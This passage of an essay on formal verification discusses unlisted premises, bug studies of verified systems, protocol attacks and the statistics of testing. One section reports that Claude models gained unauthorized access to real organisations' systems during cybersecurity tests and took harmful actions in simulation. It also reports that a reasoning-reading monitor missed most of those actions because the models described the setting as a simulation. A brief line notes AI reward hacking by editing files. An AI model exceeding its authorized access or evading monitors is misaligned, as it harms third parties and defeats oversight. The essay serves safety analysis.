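Littlewood and Rushby's formula covers a single demand. Over many demands, the tested channel mostly delays the harm. After 10,000 attacks the risk is back at almost 8.5 percent, because the model has almost certainly failed by then and any false premise may still be uncorrected. The delay is useful if someone finds and corrects the false premise in that time. The formula also assumes that demands are selected at random, which is not true when an attacker chooses them. In the worst case, $p_A$ rises to 1 and the verified channel is the only protection left.

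### Safeguards that fail together

On February 8, 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the system used whichever was healthier. Both had known faults, and the one selected could not send its commands to the aircraft's data network. A backup system should have produced a low-fuel warning, but the cockpit display used the backup only if both computers had failed completely. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

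Littlewood and Rushby blame the requirements, which both the main system and its backup relied on. A monitor that checked whether each program met its requirements would have found nothing wrong. They suggest checking a property taken directly from the safety argument, such as a minimum level of fuel in the tanks that feed the engines. That monitor could still fail along with the main system if both read the same broken fuel sensor.

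The same problem arises when engineers pair a machine-learning component with a conventional guard. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends analysing whether the two are really separate, since both may depend on similar input data. It also describes keeping machine learning out of the guard as reasonable, because the guard needs more assurance than the component it monitors.

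A second safeguard can also cause harm by acting when it should not. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had been programmed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as bad data from a failed data network, on the false premise that no real aircraft would roll so quickly. The aircraft did roll that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the displays. The monitor had worked as specified, so a proof that its code met the specification would have succeeded.

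### Tests that relied on isolation

In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests with fictional targets. The models ran without the safeguards that come with released versions so that testers could measure what they could do. Anthropic writes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that running models this way is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

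A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew about it until Anthropic searched its records in July 2026, though the earliest incident dated from January. According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The argument that isolation was sufficient to make the tests safe was informal, but it had the same structure as a formal guarantee. Its conclusion depended on a stated premise about configuration, and when that premise was false, the only remaining protection was the models' own behaviour. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked, but it also regards the models' behaviour as a second failure.

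The two layers were not independent. The testers believed that the machines were isolated, so they told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. The mistake that opened the network therefore also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. This does not fully explain the models' behavior. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, disregarded considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. Another model did stop when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that case from earlier points.

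Anthropic later built a simulated version of one of the tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world. If the 80 percent rate did apply, a second layer with that failure rate would prevent only a fifth of the harm after isolation had failed.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new blocking monitors caught them reliably. But another monitor, which reviews a model's actions afterwards and reads its written reasoning, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. The reasoning described the setting as a simulation, and the monitor relied on that description. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the same monitor flagged about half of the actions.

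## Whether the list of premises is complete

Engineers can add a backup or a monitor for a premise only if they know they rely on it. If a guarantee depends on an unlisted premise, auditors who work through the list will not examine that premise, and nobody will count it when adding up the doubts about the premises.

### Two kinds of completeness

A list of premises is logically complete if the formal conclusion follows from it alone. Proof checkers enforce this, and Lean has a command that prints every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that a theorem depends on.

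A list can also be complete in the sense of covering everything the deployed system's behaviour depends on. No proof checker can establish this. Suppose a checker has confirmed that the premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ imply $\hat{G}$, a property of the model. People want the corresponding property $G$ of the real system. To get it they also need the bridge premise $B$, that the model fits the system:

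$$A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n \wedge B \;\Rightarrow\; G$$

Adding $B$ completes any list, because $B$ covers whatever nobody thought of. But the theorem of Suppes and Adams then counts the doubt about $B$ too:

$$U(G) \le U(A_1) + \dots + U(A_n) + U(B)$$

If a guarantee has ten listed premises with a doubt of 0.1 percent each, they add 1 percent to the limit. If the doubt about $B$ is 10 percent, the limit is 11 percent, and even a perfect audit of the listed premises would lower it only to 10 percent.

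The bridge premise is also hard to audit because no set of checks can confirm that a model is right in every respect that matters, although one observation can show that it is wrong. Engineers can make auditing easier by taking specific facts out of $B$ and listing them separately, but only if they think of those facts. For the email assistant, one such fact is that the mail program does not load images from the web. Once this is listed, a tester can check it in a minute, and slightly less doubt remains in $B$.

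How much doubt usually remains in $B$ is an empirical question. The best evidence comes from people who have searched verified systems for faults.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that coordinate over a network, often so that a service can continue when one of them crashes. The coordination protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar). They read the code, disturbed network and disk operations to see what would break, and checked for bugs known from other systems.

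They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, disk and operating system, two were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools. These interface components typically had only a few hundred lines of code, while the complete systems, including their proofs, had between 20,000 and 54,000.

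Eight of the eleven shim-layer bugs were in Verdi. Its server treated the result of a single operating system call as a client's whole request. Networks can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when it parsed the first piece. The server also used line breaks to separate commands but did not check for line breaks inside a client's data, so a client could hide a second command in the first. When saving its state to disk, the server erased the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

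Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its shim layer sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could replace a newer value with an older one. The developers replied that Chapar guarantees consistency if the communication properties in their formal model hold. The list of premises therefore included reliable communication, but the shim layer made that premise false. An auditor could have found this by asking how the servers sent messages.

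One bug in Verdi involved a premise that was not on any list, namely that the server would have enough stack memory. A function that a tool had generated from verified code used more stack memory the further a recovering computer had fallen behind. When the computer was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of stack memory and crashed the server. The proof did not take stack memory into account, so reviewing its premises would not have revealed the bug.

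The specification bugs would have let faulty servers pass verification, though they did not make the existing servers give wrong answers. Clients often resend a request when they get no reply, so a server should recognise the repeat and not carry it out again. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the gap but did not consider it a bug, because their definition of the property they had proved does not include executing each request only once.

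One of the tool bugs showed that the list of premises was incomplete even in the logical sense. IronFleet's package contained incompatible software libraries, which made the prover crash on starting. The tool that ran the prover stopped reading the output at a line that reported no errors, so it missed the next line, which reported the crash. It would then accept any program as verified, including one that asserted a falsehood. The researchers found no faults in the core of the verifier, the part that reasons about proofs. But the guarantee also depends on the checker having run on the code, a premise that authors seldom list.

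Fonseca and colleagues also built tools to look for such gaps. One disables parts of a program at random and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, it contains a feature that the specification does not require. For one IronFleet function, the tool took 18 attempts on average to remove the check for repeated requests without failing verification, and for another it took 8,015. The whole toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but the researchers built it after finding those bugs, so this figure does not show how many unknown bugs it would find elsewhere.

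### Whether the proofs prevented protocol bugs

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used, unverified distributed systems. They found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. This suggests that the proofs had prevented such bugs, but the researchers warn against comparing the counts directly. The unverified systems had far more features and users, and users and developers had reported their bugs, whereas the researchers themselves had searched the verified prototypes.

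In a message to a system safety mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques. Jones wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study does not answer this question. Its closest evidence is a mention that other researchers had found several bugs in an unverified implementation of Raft, the protocol that Verdi uses.

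Of the 555 bugs in the sample of reports, 12 (about 2 percent) were in the protocol, and 390 (about 70 percent) were in management tools or the storage of data on individual machines. A proof of the protocol alone would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place, although a protocol bug can do more damage than a typical fault in a management tool.

### Random programs for a verified compiler

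Compilers allow a fairer comparison, because a tester can give the same programs to verified and unverified ones. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) did this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler had translated the program incorrectly.

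"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs found in 11 compilers over three years. One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers have proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program being compiled. All 11, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

Six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end were one of two sources of its mistranslations. The front end converts the source text into the form where the proofs begin. In one case it treated a comparison with −1 as unsigned, which reversed the result. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to cover more of this conversion.

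The other two bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can be no lower than −32,768, but the model omitted this limit. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, and the proof was still correct about the processor in the model. The developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject numbers that didn't fit. It did, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program.

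The testers found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the stage that makes programs faster, but they found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers. In two widely used compilers, GCC and LLVM, the middle end accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs and 75 of the 202 bugs they reported, respectively. By early 2011 they had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find mistranslations.

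This is stronger evidence for concentration than the study of distributed systems, because Csmith did not target unverified code. But CompCert is a smaller compiler with fewer optimizations, so its simplicity may explain some of the difference. Csmith also leaves out large parts of C, such as floating-point numbers and recursion.

Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that Csmith eventually seemed to run out of bugs in GCC and LLVM too, and that other methods then found many more. A program generator can stop finding bugs because it never exercises the parts of a compiler where they remain. Six years of unsuccessful testing therefore cannot show that CompCert has no mistranslations left, and the proof shows it only if the models are right. Regehr, who helped develop Csmith, says one can gain confidence in CompCert by examining such details as whether its formal descriptions of C and of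 x86 processors "are done right", or by another method, such as comparing its results with those of other compilers.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries

Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* studies two Rust libraries from the company Cryspen: libcrux, and hpke-rs, which encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. Kobeissi uses the term "verification boundary" for the line between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them. The study describes thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in verified specification and proof code.

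One of the nine was a byte-order error that caused real decryption failures in the Signal messenger's post-quantum encryption. Another was a counter in hpke-rs that could pass its maximum and return to zero, which would make the library reuse numbers it must use only once.

Two more were in libcrux's code for checking ML-DSA signatures, a kind designed to withstand quantum computers. The standard requires the checker to reject a signature if any number in one part of it is too large, and at one security level the numbers must be below 524,092. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's company, shows that libcrux compared them with 1,048,380. The encoding allows nothing above 524,288, so the check could never reject a signature. Software that follows the standard never produces a signature with numbers over the limit, but a dishonest signer could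 produce one that libcrux would accept and other software would reject.

According to the same post, the build settings for ML-DSA listed 27 modules for verification, mostly for arithmetic and encoding. The list did not include the top-level code that users call to sign messages and check signatures. A user who knew only that libcrux was "formally verified" could easily have assumed that this code was included.

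Kobeissi also compared Cryspen's libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library. The same types of failure arose in both, so failures at the boundary of verification are not unique to Cryspen. The projects differed considerably in how they managed these failures, including how systematically they documented what was verified, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users the scope.

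### Errors inside the boundary

Kobeissi's first findings, published on February 5, 2026, concerned unverified code. A week later Bhargavan, Cryspen's co-founder, wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux so far. The same post listed many things users still have to trust, including the Rust compiler, the system libraries and Cryspen's verification tools. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, responded with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which describes three errors in the specifications and proofs for the encryption standard ML-KEM. The company added a fourth, for ML-DSA, a few days later.

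The first error is easy to reproduce. To save space, ML-KEM rounds numbers to $d$ binary digits, and the recipient later expands each shortened number $x$ again. The right formula is:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329\,x + 2^{d-1}}{2^d} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down. The specification had the constant 1,664 in place of $2^{d-1}$, apparently copied from the formula for shortening numbers, where it is correct. If $d = 1$ and $x = 0$, the right answer is 0, but the specification gave 832. The Rust code that users run had the right formula.

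Symbolic Software found no wrong output from the running code in any of the four cases:

| Error | Effect on the running code | Would checking the proofs have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong constant in the ML-KEM specification | None, the code is correct | Yes, because code and specification disagree |
| Missing step in the ML-KEM encryption specification | None, the code is correct | Yes, for the same reason |
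| A supporting claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | None reported | Yes, because the claim is false |
| ML-DSA specification multiplies a number by itself instead of by a second number | None, the code is correct | No, because the checker accepts the relevant axioms without proof |

Nobody had found the first three errors because the build system accepted the relevant proofs by default without checking them, yet the project's status file listed those modules as verified. As in IronFleet, the false premise was that the checker had run. These errors are therefore poor evidence that proof checking fails, since a completed proof would have forced the developers to notice that the code and the specification disagreed.

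The fourth error is more troubling, because running every proof would not have revealed it. The specification defines a multiplication function that takes $x$ and $y$ but returns $x \times x$. Several axioms then give the function the properties of true multiplication. One implies that it returns 6 for $x = 3$ and $y = 2$, but the definition gives 9. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a proof that used both the definition and this axiom could establish anything.

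Symbolic Software concluded that "verified" is "an empty word" when the axioms are false. That is too strong for proofs that use only the axioms. The definition was hidden from the program that searches for proofs, and the axioms match what Intel's processors do, so such proofs can still be right about the running code. Someone would have to correct the definition and recheck the proofs to find out whether they are.

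### Who was right about the verified code

Bhargavan and Kobeissi are partly discussing different things. If "verified code" means running code with a completed and checked proof, none of the four errors refutes Bhargavan's statement, though the status file was wrong regardless. Kobeissi also counts errors in the specifications and proofs, which matter to users because a proof is only as good as the specification it uses.

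Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Bhargavan led development of these tools and libraries, and Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* appears on a website that also promotes hpke-ng, the company's competitor to hpke-rs. But the code is public, so readers can check the wrong constant for themselves.

Cryspen has since responded mostly with repairs. The developers merged fixes for the two faults in the ML-DSA signature check on March 4, 2026, and credited the discoverer. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", meaning the public warnings about the bugs. Cryspen has not directly answered the four findings about specifications and proofs in any later post on its blog.

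### The step from program to model

Even a checked proof with a correct specification can be about the wrong program. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust code into F*, and people then prove theorems about the translation. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) looked for places where the translation differs from the original Rust.

One difference is what happens when a sum is too large for the space reserved for it. In Rust's debug mode, which developers use for testing, the program stops with an error. In the release mode that users normally run, the result silently wraps around, as a car's odometer does after its highest number. The F* version behaves like debug mode. A theorem that a program either gives the right answer or stops can therefore be true of the F* version while the program on a user's machine continues with a wrong answer.

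The model leaves some operations undefined. The encryption method ChaCha20 repeatedly rotates the binary digits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. In hax's F* library, the only axiom about rotation was that the result is a number of the right size. The same proof would therefore have passed for a weakened cipher that rotated by 15 places instead of 16. Running the cipher on ordinary test data would have revealed that mistake immediately.

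Kobeissi built five programs to demonstrate such gaps, and F* fully accepted three of them. These programs do not show faults in libcrux itself, and Symbolic Software confirmed that hax does verify simple arithmetic and loops with a fixed number of steps. Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026) has since added a route in which the programs Charon and Aeneas translate Rust into Lean without the translation engine that Kobeissi criticised. The new route may be better, but its users have to trust Charon and Aeneas.

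AI is making it much cheaper to extend proofs to more code. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, which wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99, without changing the code that runs. CryptoProver uses automatic checks to stop the AI from faking success, for example by editing files it is supposed to leave alone. But the system starts from a trusted library and from contracts, which state what the code must do, and its proofs cover only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions. Cheaper proofs can eliminate bugs like the nine in unverified code, but they do not show that the contracts are right or that the model matches the machine.

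### The Wi-Fi handshake

Some omissions have nothing to do with programming mistakes. When a device joins a password-protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point agree on a fresh key by exchanging four messages, known as the 4-way handshake. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the handshake keeps the key secret and authenticates each side to the other. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to read traffic protected by this handshake.

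The attack exploits how the protocol handles a lost message. After the third message, the device sends the fourth, installs the key and starts encrypting data. It numbers its packets, and the encryption is secure only if the device never reuses a packet number with the same key. An attacker within radio range can block the fourth message. The access point then resends the third message, and the device reinstalls the same key and restarts its packet numbering.

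Each packet number and key together produce a string of digits $k$, which the device combines with the plaintext $p$ by the operation $\oplus$ (exclusive or) to get the encrypted text $c$. Using $\oplus$ twice with the same $k$ cancels it out, so if two packets share a number:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (p_1 \oplus k) \oplus (p_2 \oplus k) = p_1 \oplus p_2$$

An attacker who knows or can guess one of the plaintexts can now calculate the other without ever learning the key.

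The 2005 theorem still held, since the key stayed secret and neither side mistook the other's identity. Its model ended once the two sides agreed on a key and did not cover installing it, so the proof did not require a device to install each key only once. But users wanted the handshake in order to protect their data, and that protection depended on the missing condition. Windows and iOS happened to resist this version of the attack because they violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message.

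In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a formal analysis that models key installation and packet numbers, and so includes the condition that had been left implicit in the bridge premise. They proved that the handshake with the 2017 repairs resists these attacks.

### TLS with a shared key

TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. Researchers analysed it formally while it was still a draft, so its proofs were unusually thorough. It usually relies on certificates for authentication, but two parties can also authenticate each other with a secret key agreed on in advance. If Alice receives a reply that only a holder of the key could have produced, and only she and Bob have the key, she concludes that Bob replied.

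In *Selfie* (2019), Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron pointed out that Alice also holds the key she shares with Bob. Suppose her computer uses that key both to open connections and to accept them. An attacker intercepts her message to Bob and sends it back to her own machine. Her machine has the key, so it answers correctly, and the attacker passes the answer back. Alice now has a secure connection to her own machine but believes it leads to Bob. If she uses it to send Bob a backup of her files, the backup ends up on her own disk.

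The attacker does not learn the key or read the data, but mutual authentication fails because Alice is wrong about who is at the other end. The existing proofs did not cover the case where one party uses the same key as both client and server. Drucker and Gueron described the gap and extended the model to include the missing assumption.

That assumption was already true for many systems. For example, a sensor that only opens connections cannot receive its own message as a server. In other systems, an operator can make the assumption true by using a separate key for each direction. The premise is easy to understand, check and satisfy, but operators had no reason to check it until someone wrote it down.

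### What the bug counts can show

Leaving aside CompCert's crashes, the three studies of software describe 37 faults. By the researchers' classifications, 26 were in unverified code or in what it ran on, and 11 were in specifications, models, proofs or tools. Code covered by a completed proof misbehaved in only three cases: Verdi's stack overflow and CompCert's two instructions with oversized numbers. In all three, the proof had treated something finite in the machine as unlimited.

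Defenders of formal guarantees would expect this pattern. It partly reflects where people looked, since Kobeissi's auditing method is designed to find failures at the boundary. But Fonseca and colleagues also searched the verified protocols, and Csmith's random programs passed through every stage of the compiler. A reviewer with limited time is therefore likely to find more failures by starting at the boundary of a verified system than by starting in the middle.

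The counts do not give a failure rate. Finding no protocol bugs in eight months is evidence for the proofs only if a similar search would have found some in similar unverified code. Suppose such a search would find $\lambda$ bugs on average, scattered at random. The chance that it would find none is then $e^{-\lambda}$. That chance is 5 percent if $\lambda$ is 3, which would make the result good evidence for the proofs, but 61 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.5, which would make it weak evidence. Nobody has measured $\lambda$ by having comparable teams build the same system with and without proofs and then searching both equally hard.

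The studies also suggest that some premise will usually be missing or false. Researchers found at least one in each of the three distributed systems, in CompCert and in libcrux. Such findings are more likely to be published than searches that find nothing, but it would still be rash to treat the bridge premise as nearly certain for a complex system. The bound on harm then depends mainly on what happens when that premise is false. In CompCert, the assembler rejected the oversized numbers. No similar check protected the Wi-Fi handshake, and because the omission was in the design of the standard, devices from many manufacturers were vulnerable at once.

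## Whether the premises are easier to test than the system

Defenders of formal guarantees expect that checking whether the listed premises are true will take less work than testing the whole system, and for some kinds of premise it does. But if people can test the premises only by sampling, splitting one claim into several usually increases the amount of testing needed.

### How many tests a claim needs

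Suppose a system fails on a share $q$ of the occasions when people use it. If testers try it $n$ times and the trials are independent, the chance that they see no failure is $(1-q)^n$. If they do see none, they can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any value of $q$ for which that chance is below 5 percent. The highest rate they cannot reject is:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

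This "rule of three" gives the 2.3 percent limit for the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and higher confidence takes more. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) reports that testers put the primary protection system at Sizewell B through 5,000 simulated demands, which supported a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands with 99 percent confidence.

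The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, that no trial influences another, and that testers recognise every failure. These conditions are fairly easy to meet for a reactor protection system, which resets after each shutdown and should shut the reactor down in every simulated emergency. Someone testing the email assistant has to guess what attackers will write and may not notice data leaving by an unexpected route. Testers can allow for some of these doubts in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, allow for doubt about whether trials are independent and still obtain a conservative limit on the failure rate.

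### What splitting costs

Suppose the assistant's developers want 95 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of messages lead to a breach. By the rule of three, testing the whole assistant takes 3,000 trials. If they instead test the four premises separately and divide the 0.1 percent equally among them, each premise is allowed 0.025 percent and needs 12,000 trials, for a total of 48,000.

Even that is too few, because each of the four results may be misleading. *Establishing Fault Tolerance for a Class of Systems by Experiment* (White, 2021) cites a theorem that losses of confidence add up, so four limits with 95 percent confidence each may give only 80 percent confidence that all four are right. Raising the joint figure to 95 percent requires 98.75 percent confidence in each limit, or about 17,500 trials per premise and 70,000 in all.

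Bishop and Povyakalo's method is more economical because it limits the total failure rate without first limiting each part. If each of the four premises passes $n$ independent trials, the probability of that clean record is:

$$(1-q_1)^n(1-q_2)^n(1-q_3)^n(1-q_4)^n \approx e^{-n(q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4)}$$

The results therefore limit the sum of the four rates to $3/n$, so 3,000 trials of each premise are enough. That is still 12,000 trials in total, four times as many as for the whole assistant, because each trial of the whole assistant tests all four premises at once.

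Testing the parts can still be sensible if each trial is quicker or the whole system is unavailable. At Sizewell B, engineers running these tests could get the hardware for only one component. Testing the parts also requires no extra trials when one part backs up another. If a forbidden message gets out only when two enforcing programs both fail, testers can divide 3,000 trials between the programs however they like, since a message that gets past both would show up in tests of either.

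### Proving the common case and testing the rare one

Splitting the work between proof and testing saves a lot of work when the proof covers what usually happens and leaves something rare to test. In Powell's example of two computers that must run for ten hours, the system fails on about three missions in ten million if 99.94 percent of unit failures are crashes. Showing this by testing the whole system would take about nine million missions without a failure. Both computers would work normally on nearly all of those missions, so the tests would mostly repeat what a proof can establish.

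Engineers can instead cause faults on purpose, as in the experiments Kopetz reports. If 5,000 injected faults all end in crashes, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that at least 99.94 percent of such faults do. The calculation also needs the rate at which single computers fail, which repair records can supply. But the engineers then have to assume that injected faults resemble natural ones and that the two computers crash independently.

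White proposes a similar combination for much stricter targets. Suppose the aim is to show that a flight computer has at most a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, with only a one in a billion chance that the experiment's result is wrong. Plain testing would take 21 billion flights without a failure, equivalent to 7,000 airliners flying continuously for 3,000 years. White would rely on a structural argument that the system works as long as all its components work, use component failure rates to calculate when faults occur, and run laboratory tests only for those cases.

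### Failure rates too low to test

The best argument for proof, illustrated by White's figures, is that testing cannot support the most demanding claims. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, testers would wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

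Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. For someone who starts with no other information, the probability that a system with $t_0$ failure-free hours will survive another $t$ hours is:

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Showing that it has an even chance of surviving a billion hours therefore takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. A target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours can still be reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

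The difficulty is smaller for systems that act rarely. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's calculation gives an expected test time of 16 days. Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical. But Littlewood and Strigini warn in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the main doubts are then about the test equipment and the program that judges each result. They also say that no single number marks the limit of testing for all systems.

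Testing a premise can run into the same limit. Butler and Finelli discuss three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on each result. If each program fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. The premise of independence is short and explicit, but testing it means looking for joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system. Butler and Finelli conclude that this leads "back to the original life-testing problem".

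Suppose each program in a redundant system fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an analyst who took this as evidence of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Assuming independence for such programs moves the uncertainty into a premise that nobody can test any better than the original claim.

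A proof helps testers more if there is good reason to believe its premises. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start with 95 percent confidence that a system has no faults. Given that confidence, $n$ hours of testing without failure make another $10n$ failure-free hours likely. A small fleet might need assurance for 100,000 hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would support. That year's record would then help justify a larger fleet the next year.

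The reasoning holds only if future use resembles past use, so a software update or a new kind of attack can undermine it. It also needs evidence for the initial 95 percent. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without them, how much confidence a proof deserves is largely a matter of judgement.

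### Premises that need little or no sampling

A user can read a list of 20 approved addresses in a few minutes. An engineer can look up whether a mail program loads images from the web, or whether an seL4 system has device interrupts switched off. These checks have no sampling error, and they are quick enough for a program to repeat after every update.

Physical premises can also need few trials, because one test result often applies to other cases. A beam that holds 100 tonnes will hold 50, so one test covers all the lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers rely on this continuity when they design a structure for more stress than it will meet in operation. Software usually lacks this continuity. OpenSSL's faulty squaring routine gave correct answers for almost every number, and those answers were no help in finding the few it got wrong.

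Physics is also why Butler and Finelli treat hardware differently from software. They accept that two computers fail independently if each has its own casing and power supply and is electrically isolated and shielded from the environment. They admit that nobody can prove or test this at very low failure rates, but they think the physical separation makes the assumption reasonable. Programmers who work separately can still make the same mistake, and no comparable theory of human error rules this out.

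Millions of people have already tried out widely used processors and compilers, so common faults in them tend to come to light. However, this experience is relevant only to similar use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from site to site. They are also cautious about relying on a development method's record. If a method has succeeded in all of its $n$ projects so far, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, or about 92 percent after ten successes.

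The premise that no other channel leads out of the email assistant has none of these advantages. It covers everything the machine might do, including things nobody has thought of. If 3,000 attempts to find a second channel fail, the rule of three puts an upper bound on the success rate of similar attempts, but not on the probability that a channel exists. To look for one, testers would plant marked secrets in the inbox, attack the assistant and watch for the secrets anywhere outside. This is almost the same test they would use to check the original claim that private data never leaks.

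Designers can make this premise easier to check by changing the machine. If the assistant runs on a computer with no radio and a single network cable, and the enforcing program runs on a separate device at the other end of that cable, an inspector can see most of the possible routes. The inspector still has to consider unusual channels, such as the timing of permitted messages, but has much less to search.

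### Watching a premise in operation

Some premises are true at launch and become false later, so people need to keep checking them, which is possible only if the premises are stated precisely. Li and colleagues found that guarantees for software-controlled machines rarely include such precise premises, but describe one safety proof that allows at most $k$ missing measurements out of any $m$ in a row. A simple program can count missing measurements while the machine runs and raise an alarm when more than $k$ of the last $m$ are missing.

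Such a program is a runtime monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that an AI system flies and that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted area. The monitor works in three steps:

1. It observes the aircraft's position through a conventional navigation system.
2. It compares the position with the boundary of the permitted area, allowing a margin for the time it takes to turn.
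3. If the aircraft is too close to the boundary, it takes control away from the AI system and gives it to a conventional guidance system, which turns the aircraft back.

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture and, according to *GURU* (2026), have applied it to flight control and autonomous spacecraft. The guarantee that the aircraft stays inside the area then depends on the navigation system, the comparison and the guidance system, rather than on how the AI system flies. Engineers can test all three by conventional methods.

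The margin must cover every delay. If the aircraft flies at 20 metres per second, the monitor takes one second to react and the guidance system takes four seconds to turn the aircraft, the switch must happen at least 100 metres before the boundary. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each premise, the signal to watch and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has authority to resolve the alarm. Monitors can also fail, for example because their data is out of date or they raise so many alarms that people stop responding.

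Monitors offer another way to test assumptions. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) divides a safety claim into three questions: whether its assumptions hold, whether the system is safe if they do, and whether it is still safe if they do not. In the paper's example, a neural network recognises road construction signs, on the assumption that the camera works properly in specified weather. If the assumption fails, a monitor is supposed to detect this and switch the function off.

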